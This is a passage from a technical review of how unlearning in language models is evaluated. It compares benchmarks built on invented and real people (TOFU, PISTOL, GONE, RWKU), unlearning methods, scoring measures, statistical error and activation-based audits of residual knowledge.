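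Facts that are close in the graph are often similar too, since facts about the same person share names and vocabulary. When closeness and similarity differ, similarity may better predict which other facts forgetting will affect. *PrivUn* (2026) found that the side effects of removing personal data did not follow explicit relationships such as social networks, so forgetting one person's details could affect those of someone with no link to them.

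The form of a question can also affect how well a model answers it after unlearning. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of neighbor. If the target fact is that the historian Benedetto Varchi was born in Florence, information about Florence is a direct neighbor, and information about other Italian historians of the period is an indirect one. The third kind shares only the sentence structure, and the paper cites earlier work that found it the most affected. Results from SUITE partly support this finding. After gradient ascent with retained data, Llama kept only 17% of its accuracy on unrelated questions in the same form as the forget questions, compared with 38% on the five tiers of related topics after the closest. With NPO, it kept 72% on the unrelated questions and 58% on the related topics.

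### What GONE's retain set leaves out

For each target fact, GONE tests one neighboring fact that the model should retain. This fact shares the target's subject, but its object must be more than three hops from the target's object. If the target is a film's director, the retained fact might be the film's genre. If the target is a person's birthplace, it could be the person's profession but not their nationality.

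The distance rule is impossible to satisfy if taken literally, because both objects are linked to the same subject and a path through that subject connects them in two steps. The rule works only if the search follows links in one direction or ignores the shared subject.

The rule's purpose is sound, because nationality is a clue to birthplace and a method shouldn't lose points for removing a clue. But the rule also excludes harmless facts about the object and its surroundings, where damage is likely. A method could destroy all of the model's knowledge about a director and still get a perfect retain score for the film. Some of the permitted relations are also easy to guess, such as a person's sex or a city's continent.

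Dahal and colleagues' own measurements suggest this gap in coverage. They compared the retained questions with the forget questions by cosine similarity and found that only 1.6% of the pairs were highly similar. Even in this carefully separated set, the average answer probability after unlearning was 0.75 for the most similar quarter of the questions and 0.85 for the least similar quarter. There are no corresponding figures from before unlearning, so part of that difference could have existed already. SUITE's closest tier, which includes questions such as the year of Challenger's first flight, covers the kind of fact that GONE lacks, one that is close to the target but doesn't help infer it.

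### Why a retain score can rise

In GONE, the retain score rose after unlearning in half of the 16 combinations of method and model, even though unlearning would be expected to leave retained knowledge unchanged or damage it. It rose from 0.728 to 0.938 with NPO on Llama and from 0.653 to 0.834 with gradient ascent on Mistral.

Like Mistral's multi-hop scores, the starting values are lower than expected given the known-fact filter, perhaps because the original model worded correct answers differently from the references.

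Any training on questions with short answers could then raise the score by teaching the expected style. Choi and colleagues saw a similar rise in Phi-3.5-Mini after training on retained data. A method that trained on the retained questions themselves would also have taught the model their answers. Neither explanation fits gradient ascent on Mistral very well, since plain gradient ascent only makes the answers it trains on less likely. But it can still change how a model writes. ROUGE recall doesn't penalize extra words, so a model that starts to give longer answers is more likely to include the right ones.

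A change of style would affect the forget questions too. NPO on Llama multiplied the retain score by 1.29. If it inflated the other scores by the same factor, the corrected retained shares would be about 31% for direct questions and 68% for reverse questions, instead of 39% and 88%. The reverse leak would remain. A better correction would compare each unlearned model with a control model trained on the same retained data without any forgetting. This would separate what the unlearned model lost from what it learned about the test.

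### Using neighbors as anchors

NEDS, short for Neighborhood-Expanded Distribution Shaping, builds the protection of neighbors into the unlearning. For each target, it selects ten facts about entities that resemble the target's subject or lie near it in the graph. It applies NPO to the target and ordinary training to these ten facts, which Dahal and colleagues call anchors:

total loss = NPO loss on the target + λ × loss on the anchors.

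A larger λ makes the anchors count more. NEDS is meant to cancel the part of each weight change that would also alter the neighbors. It therefore trains a model to keep one kind of neighbor, while the connectivity score improves when the model loses another kind.

On GONE's questions, NEDS removed all direct and nearly all multi-hop answers from both models, but 30% of the reverse score remained on Llama and 69% on Mistral. On Mistral, NEDS leaked more than NPO. The anchors are other facts, so they do nothing to make the model forget the target in the opposite direction. NEDS had the highest retain score of all methods on Mistral, at 0.839. On Llama it scored 0.698, slightly below the original model and far below NPO's 0.938.

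Dahal and colleagues also tested whether NEDS needs well-chosen neighbors by replacing up to 80% of the anchors with random entities. The retain score barely changed, and they interpret this as robustness. But in that experiment, NEDS with the correct anchors had a direct UE of 0.062, compared with 1.000 in the main results and 0.074 for the untouched model. By this measure the model had forgotten nothing, so there was little damage for the anchors to prevent.

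RWKU's neighbor set is a harder test because its questions can be close to the target knowledge. On Llama, NEDS reduced the neighbor score from 90.7 to 57.7, while gradient ascent with LoRA reduced it only to 85.3. NEDS also removed more of the target knowledge, lowering the target score from 79.6 to 50.9, compared with 61.3 for gradient ascent. Dahal and colleagues attribute the drop in the neighbor score to RWKU's lack of a clear boundary between the target and its neighbors. But the retained data in this experiment came from general tests of reasoning, factual knowledge and fluency, which gave NEDS little information about the facts related to each person.

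## Invented people and real ones

RWKU tests whether a model can forget facts about celebrities that it learned from an unknown number of web pages. TOFU and EDU-RELAT test the same thing with invented people, using facts the model learned shortly before the test. The two kinds of benchmark have complementary strengths, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

### Teaching a model facts about people who don't exist

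A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, its original training on huge amounts of text. To add invented people, evaluators use fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small new dataset. The model trains repeatedly on the same questions and answers about them until it can reproduce the answers. The evaluators then choose some of these question-answer pairs as the forget set.

For TOFU, GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. The standard forget sets cover 2, 10 or 20 of these authors (1%, 5% or 10%). TOFU also includes questions about real authors and general world facts to check whether unlearning damages other knowledge.

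In *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found few links between TOFU's invented authors beyond a shared country of birth, and only nine were born in the United States. The researchers tried to add links by replacing half of the questions about some American authors with questions about their friends, teachers and coauthors among the others. This hardly changed how difficult the authors were to forget. But the researchers did not change the questions about those friends and teachers, so the questions described each relationship from one side only.

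Multi-hop questions about a TOFU author have to link facts through the author's own books, family or birthplace. The invented author Hina Ameen was born in Karachi. A question about the country she was born in combines her birthplace, which the model learned in fine-tuning, with the country Karachi is in, which it learned in pretraining.

### Densely linked facts in PISTOL

Qiu and colleagues built PISTOL, a program for generating invented datasets, so that they could control how the facts connect. It starts with a graph in which the nodes are companies and people and the links are contracts between them. Each contract has 20 details, such as the signing date and the parties' names and addresses, with one short question about each. Names and addresses are random strings, such as Empblq LLC and 442 Rcvvyy Boulevard, so a model can't guess them.

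The first dataset has 20 contracts and 400 questions. Company A signed eight contracts, B seven and C one. The connectivity of a contract is the number of contracts that involve either party, which is 8 + 7 − 1 = 14 for the contract between A and B and 8 + 1 − 1 = 8 for the one between A and C. If F is the ROUGE score on the forgotten contract and R the score on the retained ones, the result is a deviation score:

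100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²).

Perfect unlearning scores 0, and a model that still answers everything scores 100.

In these 2024 experiments, the better-connected contract was usually harder to forget. On Llama2-7B, gradient ascent with retained data scored 65.6 for A–B and 29.4 for A–C. With DPO the scores were much closer, at 31.6 and 25.1. Qiu and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent, and their published scores show it in 14 of 15 combinations of method and model. One of the 14, NPO on Gemma-7B, has a score that doesn't match its F and R, and recalculating it reverses the order.

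*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) repeated the comparison with answers written as full sentences and again found A–B harder to forget.

A second dataset has three separate groups of ten companies, with 9, 21 and 45 contracts. For gradient ascent on Llama2-7B, the deviation score rose with density, from 43.0 to 46.9 to 57.6. For DPO it barely changed, from 22.1 to 22.0 to 23.0. The NPO scores for the sparsest and densest groups on this model are identical, including the margins of error, so one is probably a copying mistake.

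However, density may not be the cause. A company with eight contracts also appears in eight times as much training text as a company with one. The questions also cover addresses, so if company A has eight contracts, forgetting its contract with B means forgetting an address that also appears in the seven contracts in the retain set. This conflict between the forget set and the retain set may cause part of the difficulty. Scoring only details that belong to a single contract, such as its signing date, would show how much.

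### What invention makes possible

Evaluators who invent people know every fact about them, which is how EDU-RELAT can compute everything that follows from the retained facts. They can also choose which supporting facts a model learns, which nobody can do with a celebrity. In the UIPE experiment, Wang and colleagues taught one copy of a model extra facts related to each person's private details, withheld those facts from another copy, and then made both copies forget the private details.

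Invented facts also appear nowhere else in the training data, at least at first. Qiu and colleagues warn that a fixed, published dataset can end up in the pretraining text of newer models.

The most useful advantage of invented people is that evaluators can train a model that never saw the forget set. Shah and colleagues define successful removal by comparison with such a model. For TOFU, evaluators fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on only the invented authors outside the forget set. For a real person, they would have to repeat the pretraining without that person's data, and Llama2-7B's pretraining covered two trillion tokens.

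TOFU's forget quality score compares the unlearned model with this never-trained one. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of scores could come from the same distribution. A value below 0.05 usually counts as a detectable difference. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the original model scored 0.00, and the eleven methods with a forget quality score ranged from 0.26 to 0.96, so by that threshold all eleven had made the model forget the authors. Yet the unlearned models answered between 11.8% and 29.7% of direct probes, and between 28.9% and 51.1% of three-hop probes.

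A high p-value only means the test found no clear difference, and a forget set of two authors has just 40 questions, so the test could easily have missed one. Alternatively, the comparison model might also have answered many of the probes, for example by guessing a nationality from a name. Giving it the same multi-hop probes would show which explanation is right. Shah and colleagues don't report this check, although it would take little work for TOFU.

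### Facts learned late and in few words

Fine-tuning can produce knowledge that depends on wording. In their study of how training text affects forgetting, Wu and colleagues taught Llama2-7B each fact about invented families in a single wording. The model gave the key word an average probability of 95% in the training sentence but 47% in a new wording. Training on three wordings raised the probability in a new wording to 68%. On TOFU the gap was larger, with 99% for the training wording and 12% for a new one. The 12% partly reflects the scoring, because TOFU's answers are whole sentences and a model may know a fact but phrase it differently.

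A model with such shallow knowledge may fail reworded questions before any unlearning, and the two-hop curse may also prevent it from chaining the facts. The known-fact filter hides both problems by dropping questions the model can't answer. Shah and colleagues' original model answered 86.3% of two-hop questions about TOFU's fictional authors, but this is weak evidence of how many chains it could follow before filtering.

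Fine-tuning can also damage knowledge from pretraining. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that training on new people caused this knowledge to collapse within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. Mixing in some of the old data reduced the damage. An evaluator measuring harm to real facts should therefore take the starting score after fine-tuning, so that losses from fine-tuning are not attributed to the unlearning method.

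In some benchmarks, models barely learned the invented facts they were trained on. Kwon and colleagues trained models on FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench, two benchmarks for models that process images and text, and found that the models rarely reproduced exact personal details. When naming people in photographs, the trained models also gave the invented names low probabilities, while the base model gave high probabilities to the names of 20 public figures.

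Too little repetition was one reason models learned facts about invented people poorly. FIUBench has 20 questions per person and MLLMU-Bench, by Kwon and colleagues' count, has one. In a trial with one invented person, recall of exact details rose considerably as the number of questions grew from 20 to 200, although signs of overfitting appeared at 180. Kwon and colleagues' replacement benchmark, ReMem, has 100 questions and 100 images for each of 20 people. TOFU also has 20 questions per author, but text models memorize those almost perfectly, at least in the original wording. The number of questions alone doesn't show whether a model has learned the facts, so evaluators need to measure how well it has learned them.

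### Real people and uneven fame

Training text usually describes a real person in many wordings and includes many facts about them that support one another. Tests on real people are therefore closer to a real erasure request. But evaluators seldom know what the training text contained, and some facts appear in it far more often than others.

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested how much this matters, first with invented people and then with real facts. In the first experiment, they trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. About a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the rest. The researchers then tried to make the models unlearn answers to questions about details such as a person's employer.

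For the smallest model, accuracy on those questions fell below 20% whether the people were common or rare in the training text. But when the model had to complete a sentence from a biography, it retained about 20 percentage points more accuracy for the common group. Larger models suppressed the answers to questions while retaining more of the biographies. Training the models to say "I don't know" did not produce this frequency effect, and biography completion stayed above 98% for both groups.

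The second experiment used OLMo-7B, whose pretraining text is public. Krishnan and colleagues counted how often two entities, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other. Each frequent group appeared at least 100 times as often as the matching rare group. The rare facts again disappeared faster and more completely.

Frequency may not be the only reason. The common group's extra biographies used different sentence templates, so the group also appeared in more wordings. Real facts that appear often probably also have more support. Either way, an average over famous people can hide large differences between them.

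This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing all the training facts helps unlearning, which did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons, because their score measures selectivity. Unlearning can be more selective when a model has learned everything more thoroughly, even if the facts it has seen often are harder to erase.

The way real text mixes facts is a bigger obstacle. In Wu and colleagues' tests with mixed paragraphs, the area under the curve was mostly close to 0.5, so unlearning was hardly selective. When the forget set covered everything about 12 people, and so matched whole paragraphs, the area rose in every comparison, by 0.02 to 0.13. TOFU's standard task, forgetting everything about an author, is therefore easier than forgetting only some facts about a person, such as their address but not their career.

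### Harry Potter as a case in between

Characters in well-known fiction are invented, but as with real people, the model learned about them in pretraining, from the novels themselves and from reviews, encyclopedias and fan sites. Evaluators can extract a fairly complete graph from the seven Harry Potter books, but they can't list everything else written about the characters. A comparison model that never encountered Harry Potter would again require new pretraining.

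Fiction can also contain clues to the facts being tested. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still guess it from their surname. PISTOL prevents such guesses by using random letters as names.

### Pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge compared

The most direct comparison comes from models that process images and text. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) paired real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. They fine-tuned the models on the invented subjects, then applied NPO with the same settings to both the invented and the real ones. In both models tested, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, performance on the invented subjects dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly.

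The pairs match in subject but differ in how often, how recently and in how many forms each fact appeared in the model's training data. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuned knowledge is easier to remove in practice, but not which of these differences is responsible.

Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. If a model learned the target only through fine-tuning, restoring the earlier weights removes it at no cost to older knowledge. If the target comes from pretraining, they prove under certain assumptions that other knowledge must suffer. When the score on the target has to fall by γ, the loss elsewhere is at least

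μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K,

where K, μ and ε₀ are constants in their assumptions. This is above zero only if γ is greater than 2Kε₀/μ, so the formula guarantees a cost only when enough has to go. The argument about restoring weights also doesn't apply to TOFU or PISTOL as they stand. Their retain sets consist largely of invented facts from the same fine-tuning, and restoring the old weights would erase those too.

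The best method may also depend on where the knowledge came from. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the same methods to real facts and to PISTOL's contracts. The editing methods, AlphaEdit and WISE, replaced the correct answers with a refusal. These are the ROUGE scores on Llama2-7B, where a good method scores low on forgotten facts and high on retained ones.

| Method | Real: forgotten | Real: retained | PISTOL: forgotten | PISTOL: retained |
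|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model's answers to all the real questions but was fairly selective on PISTOL's contracts. AlphaEdit did the reverse. An evaluator with only one of these datasets would recommend the wrong method for the other. But the datasets differ in more than the origin of their facts. The real forget set had 40 questions and PISTOL's had 20. PISTOL's questions also closely resemble one another, which could make it harder to change one answer without affecting the rest.

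Not every method shows this split. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports that its method removed real knowledge as well as fine-tuned facts about 20 TOFU authors.

Qiu and colleagues put Goldman Sachs and William Shakespeare into PISTOL's densest group of contracts to test whether their finding about connectivity extends to pretrained knowledge. With gradient ascent on Llama2-7B, the deviation score was 57.6 with random names, 58.2 with Shakespeare and 62.1 with Goldman Sachs. They conclude that better-connected pretraining data is harder to forget. But the contracts were still invented, and the model learned them through fine-tuning. At most, the experiment shows that a famous name makes an invented fact harder to remove, and even that is uncertain with only two names.

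### The same test on both kinds of people

Shah and colleagues' multi-hop test revealed almost the same amount of residual knowledge about celebrities as about TOFU's invented authors, although the gap that Chew and colleagues found would lead one to expect much more about the celebrities. Across twelve methods and three depths, accuracy on the two groups never differed by more than 3.4 percentage points. Average accuracy at one, two and three hops was 20.6%, 26.8% and 33.7% for the invented authors and 20.1%, 27.0% and 33.9% for the celebrities.

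Each figure is based on at most six people, so larger gaps could easily have arisen by chance, and such close agreement is probably partly luck. The two studies also measured different things. Chew and colleagues tracked the speed of forgetting, while Shah and colleagues tested models after unlearning had finished, when slower forgetting may have caught up. A matched comparison on text, with scores after every pass through the data, could test this explanation.

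Qian and colleagues ran their benchmark on real facts from MQuAKE and on the Harry Potter novels. No method combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery attacks and intact reasoning on either collection. This comparison doesn't test the effect of fine-tuning, since the models knew both from pretraining.

It also doesn't show whether the same question forms leak in both collections. Qian and colleagues don't say which collection their scores for the six forms come from. For PALU on Llama, the highest of these scores is 80.6%, but the overall forget quality they report on MQuAKE is 93.0%. Either the scores by form don't come from MQuAKE, or they calculated the overall figure differently.

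### Which findings carry over

| Finding | Invented people | Real people and facts |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions can reveal what direct ones miss | Found on TOFU | Found on RWKU |
| Unlearning damages nearby facts most, on average | Found on TOFU | Found on RWKU |
| Frequent facts are harder to forget | Found in small models trained from scratch | Found in OLMo-7B |
| Densely linked facts are harder to forget | Found on PISTOL | Tested only with real names in invented contracts |
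| Facts that share a paragraph with retained facts are harder to forget | Found on the enlarged EDU-RELAT | Not tested in the same study |
| The target still follows from retained facts | Shown with exact rules on EDU-RELAT | Judged by a language model on YAGO3-10 |
| Reverse questions can reveal what direct ones miss | Not tested by GONE or SUITE | Found on both |

The first three findings are the most likely to hold generally, although the first two rest mainly on Shah and colleagues' small samples. Wu and colleagues expect their results on training text to extend to pretraining, but they leave the test to future work because it would require pretraining a model on controlled text. Testing reverse leaks on invented people would take special preparation, because a model that learned each fact in only one direction could not leak it in the other.

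Krishnan and colleagues' first experiment suggests a way to fill several of these gaps. Their models learned about invented people during pretraining, so the evaluators knew every fact and how often it appeared, and could feasibly train another model without the forget set. But the biographies describe unconnected individuals. Adding families like those in EDU-RELAT, with each relationship stated in both directions and in many wordings, would allow exact tests of deduction, chaining and reversal on knowledge learned during pretraining. The models would still be far smaller than the ones people use.

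## Scoring the answers and ranking the methods

Every comparison of methods or kinds of question depends on how the evaluator scores the answers. The experiments use five main measures, and each can give an answer the wrong score.

| Measure | When the model gets credit | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The answer is identical to the reference | "Soccer" is wrong if the reference is "association football" |
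| Word overlap (ROUGE-L recall) | The answer contains words from the reference, in the same order | "Stephen King" gets half credit if the reference is "Tabitha King" |
| Rank among candidates | The correct answer is more probable than the alternatives | A model that can no longer write a correct answer may still rank it first |
| Yes/No/Unknown probabilities | "Yes" is the most probable option, with enough confidence | A model trained to avoid "Yes" seems to have forgotten the fact |
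| LLM judge | A second model accepts the answer | Strict instructions can make the judge reject a correct number |

The soccer example comes from Qian and colleagues, who asked in which sport Hope Solo was a goalkeeper. Word overlap also fails here because "soccer" shares no word with the reference answer. If a model answered "association football" before unlearning and "soccer" afterward, both measures would count the fact as forgotten even though only the wording had changed.

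An LLM judge avoids this problem, but its verdicts depend on its instructions. Under Qian and colleagues' prompt for judging recovered answers, the judge must reject any response that is only a number, so it would have to reject "73" as the answer to how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. The judge must also accept any response that contains the reference answer, so "It wasn't Fudge" would count as correct when the answer is Fudge.

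Yes/No/Unknown scores are unreliable when the unlearning uses the same format as the test. When Wei and colleagues applied NegGrad+ to all of Llama's weights, the effectiveness score was 0.001 with the targets written as sentences and 0.904 with the targets written as Yes/No/Unknown questions.

### When the measure changes the finding

Choi and colleagues scored the same models by candidate ranking and by word overlap. Before unlearning, Llama scored 98.1 on multi-hop questions by the first measure and 29.2 by the second.

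The two measures can also move in opposite directions. After DPO with retained data, Phi-3.5-Mini's ranking score on chains with a forgotten fact rose from 81.4 to 91.1, while its overlap score fell from 52.6 to 6.7. The method therefore removed nothing as measured by ranking, but nearly everything as measured by overlap. That included knowledge the model should have kept, since the overlap score on retained chains also fell, from 53.8 to 9.8. DPO encourages refusals, so Phi may have refused to give answers to which it still assigned the highest probability.

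Sometimes a comparison with retained facts resolves such a conflict. These are Llama's scores before and after NPO with retained data:

| Questions | Candidate ranking | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, to forget | 99.2 → 66.8 | 58.1 → 51.2 |
| Direct, to keep | 98.9 → 94.4 | 60.0 → 74.0 |
| Multi-hop, with a fact to forget | 98.1 → 90.0 | 29.2 → 29.1 |
| Multi-hop, with only facts to keep | 98.3 → 95.4 | 28.0 → 34.5 |

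On direct questions about the forgotten facts, the retained share is 67% by ranking and 88% by overlap. But the overlap score on facts to keep rose by 23%, probably because the style of the answers changed, as may have happened in GONE. Dividing the retained share for forgotten facts by the share for kept facts corrects for this, and both measures then give 71%.

For multi-hop questions, the same correction gives 95% by ranking and 81% by overlap. Ranking therefore supports Choi and colleagues' conclusion that forgetting barely spreads along chains more strongly than overlap does.

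### Refusals, broken text and lucky guesses

A refusal contains no words from the reference answer, so word overlap counts it as complete forgetting. Dahal and colleagues report refusals separately, using a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. With in-context unlearning, Llama refused 71.5% of the time and got a perfect forgetting score on direct questions. Its weights had not changed, so nothing had been erased. Their own method, NEDS, also got a perfect score on direct questions, with no refusals. The score can't show whether those answers were plausible mistakes or nonsense.

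Broken text also counts as forgetting under exact match, word overlap and the judge's instructions, but not necessarily under candidate ranking. When Choi and colleagues used NPO without retained data to remove 1% of the facts, Llama's overlap score on multi-hop questions fell to 0.0, but the model still ranked the correct answer first for 41.0% of them. Some of these correct rankings may reflect remaining knowledge, and others may come from easy alternatives or lucky guesses.

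For multiple-choice tests, there is a simple correction for guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among n options for the rest, its expected accuracy p is

p = k + (1 − k)/n, so k = (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

Each FaithUn question has three options, so a model that recalled only 25% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would be expected to score 50%. A correction for random guessing is too small if the model can rule out an option without recalling the answer.

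Even with a known-fact filter, a test can also count wrong answers that the model already gave before unlearning as forgetting. In GONE's fill-in-the-blank test, Mistral's forgetting score on multi-hop items was 0.404 after WISE, but it was already 0.356 before unlearning, so the retained share is 93%.

### The error in a small group of questions

Even a perfect measure gives uncertain results when there are few questions. For n independent questions and an accuracy of p, the standard error is

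√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error of an accuracy p is largest at p = 0.5. For the 63 three-hop questions in GONE, this maximum is √(0.25 / 63) = 0.063, or about 6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so an observed accuracy of 50% would be compatible with a true value from about 38% to 62%. Word-overlap scores allow partial credit, and their standard error is at most about 6 points.

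Dahal and colleagues combine the three-hop questions with 254 two-hop questions in one multi-hop score. This reduces the maximum standard error to 2.8 points, but only a fifth of the combined questions are three-hop, so a weakness specific to them could go unnoticed.

Two methods are easier to compare when tested on the same questions, because only the questions on which they differ matter. If the model answers ten of the 63 questions correctly only after method A and five only after method B, the gap is 8 percentage points with a standard error of 6, so it could easily be due to chance.

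Dividing by the score before unlearning increases the standard error. Qian and colleagues' Wikidata-based dataset has 500 questions for each logical form, so the standard error in accuracy is at most 2.2 points. Dividing by Llama's starting accuracy of 65.8% on multi-hop questions raises this maximum to 3.4 points in forget quality, not counting the error in the starting accuracy. By one of their counts, their Harry Potter dataset has only 50 questions per form, which raises it to about 11 points.

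The formula assumes that each question provides separate evidence, but questions about the same person tend to succeed or fail together. Shah and colleagues sampled 100 questions of each kind. If these were divided equally between two people, and results for the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the 100 questions would carry about as much information as 17 independent ones:

100 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 17.

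Adding people to such a test therefore helps more than adding questions about the same people.

### One score for forgetting and retention

Shah and colleagues combine forgetting and retention in one overall score. They average accuracy over one-hop, two-hop and three-hop questions and subtract the result from 100 to get a forgetting score, F. The retention score, R, is the average accuracy on facts one step away, facts two steps away, and common relations elsewhere. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

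overall score = 2FR / (F + R).

For ULD, accuracy at the three depths was 11.2%, 18.7% and 28.1%, an average of 19.3%, so F is 80.7. The three retention scores average 79.7. The overall score is then

2 × 80.7 × 79.7 / (80.7 + 79.7) = 80.2,

the highest of the twelve methods.

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low. The original model, with F = 6.7 and R = 98.7, scores 12.5, whereas an ordinary average would give it 52.7. A model that answered nothing would score 0, because it would have retained nothing.

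Methods that fail in opposite ways can get almost the same overall score. In-context unlearning scored 68.3 overall, with 79.2 for forgetting (F) and 60.0 for retention (R). The task-vector method scored 67.8, with an F of 57.7 and an R of 82.3. Someone removing private data might prefer in-context unlearning, while someone who wants the model to stay useful might prefer the task-vector method.

Averaging over hops also hides a reversal. The table below recalculates the overall score using the questions at only one depth, with retention unchanged.

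| Method | One-hop only | Published average | Three-hop only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULD | 84.0 | 80.2 | 75.6 |
| In-context unlearning | 70.4 | 68.3 | 65.2 |
| Task vector | 76.6 | 67.8 | 58.9 |

On one-hop questions alone, the task-vector method beats in-context unlearning by 6 points and ranks fourth of the twelve methods. On three-hop questions alone, it loses to in-context unlearning by 6 points and ranks last, though only 1 point behind gradient ascent. ULD ranks first on both sets.

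### Does the best method depend on the question?

Shah and colleagues compared their ranking with the one from RWKU's own questions, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

For forgetting, the squared differences in rank add up to 36 across the twelve methods, so ρ = 1 − 216/1,716 = 0.87. No method moved by more than three places. The correlation for retention was 0.75. On TOFU, the correlations were 0.79 for forgetting and 0.58 for retention.

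The number of hops hardly affects the order either. The rankings of the twelve methods by accuracy on one-hop and three-hop questions have a correlation of 0.97. The task-vector method came last in both rankings, but it was much further behind the others on three-hop questions, which is why its overall score fell so far.

Qian and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B look very different. The next table compares how their six methods rank on direct questions with how they rank on each logical form.

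| Form | Correlation with direct questions | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 1.00 | Gradient ascent |
| Chain | 0.94 | Gradient ascent |
| Modus tollens | 0.89 | Gradient ascent |
| Leibniz's law | −0.26 | RMU |
| Shared property | −0.31 | RMU |
| Elimination | −0.71 | RMU |

Gradient ascent, NPO and the task-vector method rank highest on direct questions but are the bottom three on elimination questions, at least 36 points behind RMU, PALU and attention shifting. That gap is far too large to come from the choice of questions alone. The order within the bottom three means little because their scores are so close.

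The results are compatible because the two studies compare different methods on different questions. Most of Shah and colleagues' questions, like RWKU's, ask the model to produce something about a person it should forget, and a chain only adds steps to reach the answer. Qian and colleagues' chains also leave the ranking of the methods unchanged. Elimination questions can contain their own answers, so they partly test something other than memory.

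Shah and colleagues also didn't test RMU, PALU or attention shifting, the three methods that rise to the top of the ranking on elimination questions. Nine of their twelve methods were versions of gradient ascent, NPO and DPO, so a high correlation among them is weak evidence that the same would hold for other kinds of method.

The reversal doesn't hold for every model. On Qwen3-14B, the methods ranked similarly on elimination and direct questions, with a correlation of 0.77. On Qwen3-32B, the two rankings were almost unrelated (−0.14). With only six methods, these correlations are imprecise, and about one in seven random orderings would give a correlation at least as far from zero as Llama's −0.71.

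Reverse questions can change the ranking too. Dahal and colleagues tested eight methods on GONE. With Llama, NPO ranked third on direct questions but seventh on reverse ones. With Mistral, NPO rose from second to first, while gradient ascent fell from third to last. Reporting only the direct scores would leave out these differences, and averaging scores across all questions could hide them.

### Looking for traces inside the model

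All these rankings depend on a model's answers or the probabilities it assigns to them. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) instead examines whether the model's activations still show that a text belongs to the forget set, even if the model no longer gives the answer.

Goel and colleagues train two simple classifiers to make this distinction, one on the original model's activations and one on the unlearned model's. They also train the classifiers to make the same predictions. The more the classifiers can agree while remaining accurate, the more information about the forget set the two models share. Goel and colleagues call this shared information residual knowledge and measure it in bits, where one bit is enough to answer an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Information found only in the original model counts as unlearned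 knowledge.

The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and forget quality here is TOFU's p-value.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 0.62 | 0.35 bits | 0.32 bits |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 bits | 0.26 bits |
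| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 bits | 0.14 bits |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | Not reported | 0.002 bits |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, none of these methods fails the forget-quality test. The audit finds traces after all five approximate methods but almost none in the retrained model. The retrained model is an important control because a classifier might recognize the forgotten authors from features of the text unrelated to the model's memory.

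The audit can also show differences between methods with the same forget quality score. On a Gemma model, NPO and SimNPO both had a forget quality of 0.73, but NPO left 0.23 bits of residual knowledge and SimNPO left 0.13. RMU had a lower forget quality, 0.56, but left only 0.07 bits.

These small differences call for caution. According to the paper's equations, unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the information in the original model, so the sum should be the same for every method. Yet for Llama it rises from 0.63 bits with gradient ascent to 0.89 with RMU. Either the estimates contain sizable errors or the comparisons differ in some other way. The gap in residual knowledge between gradient ascent and RMU is 0.33 bits, which is larger than this discrepancy of 0.26, but the gap between NPO and SimNPO is only 0.12.

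Goel and colleagues also tested whether residual knowledge predicts how well two attacks restore what the models were meant to forget. In the first attack, they trained the models on a few harmless examples. In the second, they removed the internal direction associated with refusals. Residual knowledge correlated with the success of the first attack at 0.60 to 0.71 and with that of the second at 0.45 to 0.56. A standard test for whether a text was in the training data was a weaker predictor in every comparison, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.51. The audit can therefore reveal a risk of leaks that ordinary questions miss, but it predicts them only partly.

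It also measures something different from the graph-based tests. A model might recognize that a question concerns a forgotten author without knowing the author's birthplace, and might even need that recognition to refuse. RMU's low residual knowledge also doesn't guarantee that the model won't leak facts. In Qian and colleagues' tests on Llama, which used other facts and settings, RMU removed only 22% of the correct answers to direct questions. RMU disrupts activations, which may give it an advantage in an audit based on them.

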